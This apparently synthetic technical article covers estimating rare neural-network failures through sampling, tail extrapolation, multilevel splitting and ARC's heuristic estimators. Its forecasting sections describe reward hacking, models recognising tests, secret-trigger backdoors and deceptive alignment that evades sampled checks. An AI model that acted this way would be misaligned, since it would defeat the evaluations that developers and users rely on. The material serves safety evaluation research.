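# Estimating neural network behaviour over large input spaces without exhaustive evaluation

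## Why a network cannot be checked on every input

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed, so the same input always produces the same output. (Chatbots pick words partly at random, but the random numbers can be counted as part of the input.) People who build or regulate these systems want to know how a network behaves across all the inputs it might receive, such as how often a classifier errs or whether a chatbot will ever give a user lethal advice. There are far too many inputs to try them all, so the answers are nearly always estimates. Researchers have several estimation methods, which differ in accuracy and in how much computation they need.

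### Networks, inputs and averages

The simplest network in this field is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer takes a list of numbers, starting with the input, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, layer ℓ computes h(ℓ) = ReLU(W(ℓ) h(ℓ−1)), where h(0) is the input and W(ℓ) is the layer's weight matrix. Each entry of h(ℓ) belongs to one neuron, and its value is that neuron's activation on the given input. The *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, a 2026 contest that the platform AIcrowd runs with the Alignment Research Center (ARC, a research group unrelated to the ARC-AGI benchmark), gives an example with 8 layers of 256 neurons and about 524,000 weights. One run takes roughly a million floating-point operations (FLOPs),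 because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition.

A network's failure rate depends on the input distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. In the contest, each input number is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. For a chatbot, the relevant distribution is over the conversations its users will start, and no formula describes it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) points out that structured inputs can still fit the same mathematics. If a program turns random noise into pictures of animals and passes them to an image classifier, the program and classifier together are a single function of random noise.

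Once the input distribution is fixed, the failure probability is the average, over that distribution, of a function that outputs 1 when the network fails and 0 when it does not. An error rate is an average of the same kind. The worst case depends instead on whether any failing input exists, however unlikely.

For a small input, the average can be computed by running the network on every possible value. But an input of 100 bits, enough to store about a dozen letters of text, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that ran the network a billion times a second would take about 40 trillion years to try them all, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits and about 10²³⁶ possible values.

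### Random sampling

The usual alternative is sampling, also known as the Monte Carlo method, which draws N random inputs from the distribution, runs the network on each and averages the results. The standard measure of its accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. If a single output has variance σ², the mean squared error of the sample average is σ²/N. This is because the variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of N outputs has variance Nσ², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the formula becomes p(1−p)/N.

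The error of a Monte Carlo estimate does not depend on the number of possible inputs. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) says the method's main strength is that its accuracy does not depend on the dimension of the input or the shape of the region where failures lie, however irregular. In contrast, a regular grid with only ten values for each of the contest network's 256 inputs would have 10²⁵⁶ points.

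With 10,000 runs and a rate near 50%, the mean squared error is 0.25/10,000, so the typical error is half a percentage point and the 95% margin is about one point either side. ARC uses this case to show what a method competing with sampling has to match. In its example, a naive calculation predicts that a circuit with 100-bit inputs outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%, and about 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. Sampling requires neither access to the weights nor an explanation of why the rate is 49%. The typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, though, so one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

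### Rare failures

If a network fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1−p)^N, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/N. So N runs without a failure give only a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the failure probability. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for samples above 30, as a caution against reported complication rates of zero. A network that passes 10,000 runs could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day.

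Measuring a small failure probability p is harder than bounding it. The error has to be small relative to p, and with N sampled runs the typical relative error is about 1/√(Np). Np is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% requires about a hundred failures, which takes 100 million runs if p is one in a million. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) derives the same scaling for neural networks, with the required sample size growing roughly as 1/p.

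| Failure probability | Runs for a 10% relative error | Clean runs for a 95% upper bound at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

Mean squared error does not show how hard it is to estimate a small p. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², which is only 10⁻¹² when p is one in a million. Sampling does not achieve a lower mean squared error until N exceeds 1/p. This is why *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) measures error relative to p, so that an answer of zero counts as a large error.

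The amount of computation that sampling needs depends on the network. Running the contest's example network a hundred million times takes about 10¹⁴ FLOPs, which a desktop computer can do in minutes. A language model with ten billion weights uses around 10¹³ FLOPs to write a reply of 500 tokens, so the same sample would take about 10²¹ FLOPs, and someone would still have to judge the replies. This is feasible but takes substantial resources. A behaviour that occurs on only one input in a billion would require a thousand times more computation.

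### When the test differs from use

Drawing more samples reduces the error only for the distribution they come from. If users send different kinds of input, the estimate converges on the wrong value. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) count this among the weaknesses of ordinary tests before release, which cover too few uses and often rely on prompts chosen for their difficulty. The study took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting the way training assigns reward), the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the later measurement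 was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that gap to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which a larger sample would not have removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same kind of gap more broadly, and mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. A network is a fixed function, so it can detect a test only from its input. This is therefore a special case of the same mismatch, in which test inputs have features that real ones lack. Current models can distinguish the two fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify transcripts as tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

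It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, and *SayDo* reports no systematic influence on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites mixed results. One team trained a model to change its behaviour when it recognised a test, while another found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do.

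Some inputs are impossible for a tester to produce. ARC imagines a model that acts catastrophically when given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody is known to have factored it, so no tester can write that prompt. Methods that work from the weights also require choosing a distribution to average over, but in principle that distribution could include inputs that nobody can produce.

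### A failure that needs three conditions

ARC gives a deliberately simple example of how knowing a model's weights could help. A detector reads the model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic. In the example, someone finds that the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and works out from the model's structure and the input distribution that the conditions are independent. If each condition has a probability of one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in total, while estimating the probability of catastrophe by direct sampling would take around 10¹⁸.

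Three million runs is an optimistic figure. A million runs find a one-in-a-million condition once on average and miss it 37% of the time, so the product of three such estimates is zero in about three cases out of four. With 100 million runs for each condition, every factor is accurate to about 10% and the product to about 17%. Direct sampling would still need some 3 × 10¹⁹ runs for the same accuracy, a hundred billion times as many.

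The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ assumes, however, that the three conditions are independent. The exact formula multiplies the probability of the first condition by that of the second given the first, and then by that of the third given both. If the three conditions always occur together, the last two factors are 1 and the true probability is 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 10¹². Weaker dependence also causes large errors. If the second condition occurs in 1% of the cases where the first does, and the third in 1% of the cases where the first two do, the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and the estimate is too low by a factor of 100 million. Plain sampling takes a lot of compute, but it would have given the right answer in the first case, because 100 million runs would have produced about a hundred catastrophes.

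If the tester recorded all three conditions on every run, complete dependence would show up quickly, because the few runs that met the first condition would also meet the others. In the 1% case, the first condition would have to occur about 300 times, which takes about 300 million runs, before the second was likely to occur with it. To confirm by sampling alone that the second condition stays as rare as one in a million when the first one holds, the tester would need about 3 × 10¹² runs. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from understanding the network, and ARC's example assumes that understanding, up to small random variation. In a trained network, there is some reason to doubt independence, because the same neurons may feed all three conditions and a single odd prompt may trigger all of them.

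### Alternatives to plain sampling

Some methods still rely on sampling but get more information from each run. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. Beck and Zuev show that the ideal distribution contains only failures, and that a single draw from it gives the exact probability of failure. But specifying that distribution requires already knowing this probability, and a poor substitute can do worse than plain sampling. Other methods estimate the probability of a rare failure by extrapolating from the most extreme results in a modest sample.

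A proof about a network's weights can guarantee that its accuracy is at least some figure, and this guarantee doesn't depend on which inputs happen to be sampled. However, the bound may be too loose to be useful, such as "at least 0%", and tight bounds tend to require a lot of computation or a detailed account of how the network works.

The remaining approach is to estimate the average from the network's structure, as in the three-conditions example, without a guarantee. ARC does this with heuristic estimators, which are algorithms that accept arguments short of proof. It conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network, such estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the "matching sampling principle".

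All of these methods are compared by their error for a given amount of computation. Ten thousand runs of the contest's example network take about 10¹⁰ FLOPs and give a mean squared error of σ²/10,000. To do better, another method must achieve a lower error with the same computation or match that error with less. Its total must include any work done in advance, such as searching for an explanation of the network. For rare failures, the comparison must use relative error, because otherwise an estimator that always returns zero would win.

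## Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample of queries

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries and release it to users who send billions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in use. When a test finds no failures, the 3/N rule gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried instead to forecast failures by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test. Their method still requires running the model rather than analysing its weights.

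### From single replies to a forecast

A query that nearly always produces a refusal may still produce harmful instructions once in ten thousand replies. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. This probability varies between queries, even when none of them has produced a failure yet.

The direct way to measure how often a query produces a failure is to sample many replies to it and count the failures. This takes a lot of computation, so most of the experiments used a shortcut. The researchers chose one harmful sentence per topic and calculated the model's probability of writing exactly that sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so one run gives the probability of each token in the sentence, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole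 sentence. This method misses every other wording of the same instructions. A second shortcut calculates only the probability of the sentence's key word, given the words before it.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. If users send n queries, the highest elicitation probability among them should be near Q(n). A test of 1,000 queries gives rough values for Q(100) and Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) requires extrapolation.

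The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from −2.63 at one in a million to 0.37 at one half, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. A straight line through the scores therefore never predicts a probability above 1.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel family, for which the probability that the maximum stays below ψ is exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)), where μ and β set the location and spread. When ψ is large, the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε. The probability S(ψ) of exceeding ψ is then about e^(−(ψ−μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight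 line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

The tail of the individual scores has the same form, with a different b. Setting S = 1/n gives the forecast score, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, so each tenfold increase in queries adds the same amount to it. The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

The researchers assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. If the tail were heavier, the line would eventually forecast too little risk, and if the scores had a ceiling, it would forecast too much. The researchers support the assumption by analogy with language model training, where error falls predictably as computation grows, but they offer this only as intuition. When they measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, many, but not all, of the tails were roughly straight.

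### A worked extrapolation

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. Fitting the line to only these two points, for simplicity, gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. The score rises by 0.405 for every tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
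| 100 (from the test) | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% |
| 10 million | −0.60 | 16% |

The overall risk is larger than the worst query's risk, because many slightly less risky queries add to it. Extrapolating the same line gives about a 10% chance of at least one harmful reply to 100,000 queries, with one reply each.

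The forecast is sensitive to the highest probabilities in the sample. If the highest one were about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%, and if it were three times as large, the forecast would rise to 6.4%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, the researchers chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries on each. For four Claude models, the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They also tested whether models make misaligned choices, using 100,000 system prompts (instructions that a developer places before the conversation) and two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the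 model's weights elsewhere. The baseline method fitted a normal bell curve to all the scores in the sample.

| Quantity forecast | Average error of the tail method, in powers of ten | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, exact harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any harmful reply, exact sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
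| Worst system prompt, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make the misaligned choice likelier than not | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Yet Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the tail method's error by 0.68 powers of ten, but the baseline's by only 0.08.

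The tail method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. Let Q(n) be the value that a single query exceeds with probability 1/n. Even a forecaster who knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate the worst of n queries about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of them exceeds Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. The tail method's fitted lines therefore tend to be too high, and overestimating is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

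The most realistic experiment measured elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would match the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47 powers of ten, or a factor of three. This experiment is better evidence for the method than the exact-sentence results, though it covers deployments of at most 10,000 queries.

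The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, because checking a forecast requires running the larger set of queries too. The test and deployment queries also came from the same distribution. The study did not test attackers who adapt their queries to the model's replies, as real attackers do.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951, keeps sampling until it reaches the failures. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. The technique requires a number s(x) that measures how close input x comes to failure, with failure at zero or above. For an image classifier, s can be the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one.

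The algorithm draws, say, 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 10% with the highest s. The lowest s among these becomes the cutoff. The algorithm copies the kept inputs until it has 10,000 again, then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the cutoff. This spreads the copies over the region above the cutoff. The algorithm then raises the cutoff to keep the top 10% again, and repeats until the cutoff reaches zero. The failure probability is the product of the fractions kept, so six rounds that each keep 10% give a probability of one in a million.

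With 1,000 steps per copy, each round takes about 10 million runs. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸ takes 18 rounds, or roughly 180 million runs, whereas plain sampling would need about 10²⁰ runs for a 10% relative error. The relative error would be about 13% if the steps produced fully independent inputs, but in practice it is larger because the copies remain partly alike.

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small collision-detection network. Exact verification had shown that 172 of the 500 properties being checked could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion runs missed the eight rarest. On image classifiers, including one with about two million weights, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare. The method can miss failures in regions whose probability is below a minimum set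 by the user. It also depends on s rising as inputs approach failure, so that the cutoffs lead towards failure.

### Cheaper estimates for each query

Later work has mostly tried to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed harmful sentences with a judge model that evaluates whole replies. It uses importance sampling, drawing replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 10,000 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of 313 harmful requests, compared with 1.6% when it gave only its most likely reply to each.

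Small changes in wording could greatly change the risk of a harmful reply. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% after a harmless-looking rewrite. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, with good results. However, the predicted set was only slightly more than twice the size of the sample, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets.

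Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend the next-token scores of a model with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse has been disabled. As the blend moves towards the original model, the logarithm of the rate of harmful compliance falls roughly in a straight line, which they extend to estimate the original model's rate. On Qwen 3 4B, plain sampling needed up to 30 times as many replies to identify equally well which prompts would produce harmful compliance at least once in 100,000 attempts. The test measured how well the method separates these prompts from the others, so it is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the estimated rates.

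### Forecasts checked against real use

The simplest way to forecast the number of failures in use is to multiply the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this rule to models that each gave 9,000 replies to 90 prompts. The comparison between models depended on how failure was defined, for example on whether gibberish counted.

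The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues compared such forecasts with real traffic. It used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because rates vary widely between categories, which a forecast of no change would also capture. For GPT-5.4, simulated deployment predicted rates more accurately than the previous model's rates did in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score on the researchers' preregistered measure was no better. It did better where behaviour had changed, giving the more accurate forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more.

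The researchers estimate that the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5 instead of 21 if the simulated environment had matched the real one. People without access to OpenAI's logs can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but using it raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Both versions of the method estimate rates from failures that appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

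### Failures whose cause is missing from the sample

Tail extrapolation can forecast an unseen failure only if the sampled queries already show some of the risk. Suppose a model behaves normally unless a query contains a secret trigger phrase, which occurs in one query in a million and always causes a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no trigger. In that case, the ten highest scores, and therefore the fitted line, are the same as for a model without the trigger. In the worked example, the forecast for the worst of 10 million queries would still be 16%, although about ten of them would contain the trigger and cause a harmful reply. Multilevel splitting has the same problem if s stays flat until the whole phrase is present.

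A milder version of this problem occurs without any secret design. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a 2026 study of language models on nearly solved benchmarks, found that failures clustered at a few values of certain numbers in the questions, while changing the names made little difference. A small sample could easily miss those values.

One partial answer is to bound the total probability of failures of a kind not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, N. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 0.12%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often a developer checks it before deciding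 to stop testing. The bound covers secret triggers if test inputs follow the same distribution as real use and someone can recognise the failures. But no such bound can fall much below 3/N without further assumptions, so it cannot rule out a trigger that occurs once in a billion queries.

The main response to the objection is that most failures in ordinary use are not like this. Angell and colleagues' results support that response, since many plainly worded requests had a small chance of producing a harmful reply, which repeated sampling could reveal. Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the releases they studied, the "calculator hacking" described earlier, and found that their audit would have caught it before release. This is good evidence about common failures but weak evidence about very rare ones, because the checks after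 release also relied on samples of conversations.

The objection therefore matters more for some uses of the estimate than for others. A developer who wants to know how often users will receive harmful replies can use these forecasts, allowing for errors of the size reported. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* addresses worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under oversight while pursuing other aims. Such a model could pass every sampled test until it met the conditions for acting differently.

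## Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

All the forecasts in the previous section require running the model, whereas ARC's heuristic estimators work from its weights. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the general idea. Mathematicians often make good estimates of quantities they can prove very little about, and the goal is an algorithm that captures this kind of reasoning.

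### Quantities, arguments and estimates

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a formally defined quantity Y, such as the average output of a given network over a given input distribution, and a set Π of arguments about Y, written in a formal language. It outputs a number, G(Y | Π), which is a best guess at Y in light of those arguments. ARC compares this to a proof checker, a program that decides whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. Neither program searches for arguments itself. A proof checker needs a complete proof to establish a statement, but a heuristic estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments, and revises it as arguments are added.

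ARC's simplest example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Each argument is a calculation of one digit. With no arguments, the natural guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

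Most useful arguments identify a relationship between two quantities. Without such an argument, the default is to treat two quantities X and Y as independent and estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. Likewise, the probability that two events both occur is estimated as the product of their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence. Unlike an ordinary assumption of independence, it applies only until someone gives an argument against it.

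### Twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but a heuristic argument suggests it. About one in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, each x has a probability of about 1/(ln N)² of starting a twin pair. There should then be about N/(ln N)² pairs, a number that grows without limit as N increases.

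Further arguments refine the estimate. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is such a prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1 then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So the probability that x + 2 is not a multiple of 3 is 1/2 instead of the usual 2/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes are closer to 1. The product of all the factors, including the 2, is about 1.32.

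For N = 1 million, the default gives about 5,200 pairs and the corrected estimate about 6,900. The true number is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap comes from applying the density of primes near a million to smaller numbers, where primes are more common. Allowing for this as well gives about 8,250.

The same default can also be completely wrong. Applied to x and x + 1, it predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. The probabilities in a heuristic argument cover chance, such as how many twin primes fall in a short interval, but not the possibility that someone will later notice a relation that changes the whole calculation.

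The default can also be wrong about equations. It predicts with probability 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers, but there are none. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, and there are no small solutions. The default was right about a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, for which it predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

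It is hard to measure how often the default works. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for over 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they might have accepted bad arguments for conclusions they already believed.

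### A circuit whose gates share an input

The researchers propose Boolean circuits as a test case that is closer to neural networks. A Boolean circuit computes one output bit from several input bits through a fixed series of gates such as AND and OR. The goal is to estimate the probability that the output is 1 when the inputs are random. The simplest method goes through the circuit gate by gate and treats each gate's inputs as independent.

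The following circuit reproduces the figures in their example. It has three input bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

| Gate | Probability of 1, treating gate inputs as independent | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| a = z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| b = z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| c = z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| d = a AND c | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| e = b AND c | 3/8 | 3/8 |
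| output = d XOR e | 30/64 | 2/8 |

The estimates are right until the last gate. The output is 1 when exactly one of d and e is 1, which under independence has probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or 47%. But d and e both depend on c, so they tend to be 1 together. They are both 1 on two of the eight possible inputs, a probability of 1/4, whereas independence gives 9/64. An argument that includes this fact corrects the estimate to 3/8 + 3/8 − 2/4 = 1/4, because the probability that exactly one is 1 equals the sum of the two probabilities minus twice the probability that both are 1.

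With only eight possible inputs, trying them all is easier than estimating. Heuristic estimation has the advantage when the output is rarely 1, as in the earlier three-conditions example. If an argument shows that the output is 1 only when 256 apparently unrelated bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, are all 1, the estimated probability is immediately 2⁻²⁵⁶. If a further argument shows that two of those bits are nearly always equal, the estimate doubles.

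### A network worked by hand

The same approach works for a neural network, with averages in place of probabilities. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be standard Gaussian inputs (mean 0 and variance 1) with correlation 0.5. The network computes R₁ = ReLU(Z₁), R₂ = ReLU(Z₂) and D = R₁ − R₂, then outputs ReLU(D). The task is to estimate the average output.

The crudest method passes only means from layer to layer. R₁ and R₂ both have mean 1/√(2π), about 0.399, so D has mean 0 and the estimate is ReLU(0) = 0. This must be too low, because the output is never negative and is often positive.

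The next method also passes variances but treats the neurons as independent. ReLU sets the negative half of a standard Gaussian to zero, so the average of R₁² is 1/2, and the variance of R₁ is 1/2 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. The variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so D has a variance of 0.682 and a standard deviation of 0.826. If D is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the mean of ReLU(D) is s/√(2π), which gives an estimate of 0.329.

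Covariance propagation also keeps the relation between R₁ and R₂. For standard Gaussians with correlation ρ,

average of R₁R₂ = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / 2π,

which is about 0.3045 for ρ = 0.5. Subtracting the product of the means, 0.1592, leaves a covariance of 0.145. The variance of D is now 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.145 ≈ 0.391, its standard deviation is 0.625, and the estimate is 0.249.

The average output of this small network can also be calculated exactly. The output equals max(Z₁, Z₂, 0) − max(Z₂, 0). For any three numbers, the largest minus the smallest is half the sum of the three distances between them. The distances between Z₁, Z₂ and 0 are |Z₁|, |Z₂| and |Z₁ − Z₂|. With a correlation of 0.5, Z₁ − Z₂ is also a standard Gaussian, so each distance averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. The largest minus the smallest therefore averages 1.197, and by symmetry the largest averages half of that,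 0.598. Subtracting 0.399, the average of max(Z₂, 0), gives an average output of 0.199.

Covariance propagation's estimate is thus 25% too high, even though it gives D the correct mean and variance, because it assumes that D is Gaussian. Z₁ and Z₂ are both negative a third of the time, which makes R₁, R₂ and D all exactly 0. The true distribution of D therefore has a spike at 0 that a Gaussian lacks, and it must have more values far from zero to have the same variance. Variance depends on squares, so these values add much more to the variance than to the average distance from zero. That average distance is therefore smaller for D than for a Gaussian with the same variance. The average of ReLU(D) is half that distance, so the Gaussian assumption makes the estimate too high.

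Adding an argument about the spike removes most of the error. If D is 0 with probability 1/3 and Gaussian otherwise, the Gaussian part needs a variance of 0.391 × 3/2 ≈ 0.587 to keep the overall variance the same. The estimate becomes 2/3 × 0.766/√(2π) ≈ 0.204, which is 2% too high.

| What the calculation keeps | Estimate | Error | Sampled runs with the same mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
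| Means | 0 | −0.199 | 4 |
| Means and variances | 0.329 | +0.130 | 9 |
| Means, variances and covariance | 0.249 | +0.050 | 62 |
| The same, and the spike at zero | 0.204 | +0.004 | about 8,800 |

The last column uses the variance of a single output, 0.156. Covariance propagation takes a few dozen arithmetic operations here, so it takes less computation than 62 runs of the network. But more sampling would keep reducing the error, whereas repeating covariance propagation leaves its error at 0.050. Reducing that error requires finding another fact about the network.

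### Moment propagation in engineering

Engineers developed these calculations for other purposes, such as predicting how noise in the input affects a network's output. They call the approach moment propagation or moment matching, because the mean and covariance are the first two moments of a distribution. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) cites formulas for ReLU and step functions that Frey and Hinton published in 1999.

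The difficulty has always been computing the covariance between two neurons after the activation function. It depends on five numbers: the two neurons' means, their variances and their covariance before activation. Many researchers avoided the problem by treating the neurons as independent or the input noise as small. Others considered only inputs with mean zero, which makes the formula in the worked example short. In 2024, Wright and colleagues wrote the covariance as an infinite series in the correlation between the neurons, but the series has to be truncated because each coefficient must be derived by hand. Kuang and Lin found exact formulas for ReLU and four other activation functions. Their formulas also cover residual layers, which add a linear function of the layer's input to its output.

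They measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. On random networks with large input variance, the median error was tens to thousands of times smaller than with common alternatives. On a network with uncertain weights, it was about ten times smaller than with a leading earlier method. For smooth activation functions, they also proved an error bound that falls sixteenfold when the spread of the input halves, whereas the error of the usual linear approximation generally falls only fourfold. This is useful evidence from outside ARC that covariances matter. However, the comparisons are with other propagation methods, and sampling supplied the reference values, so the results do not show whether propagation or sampling is more accurate for the same amount of computation.

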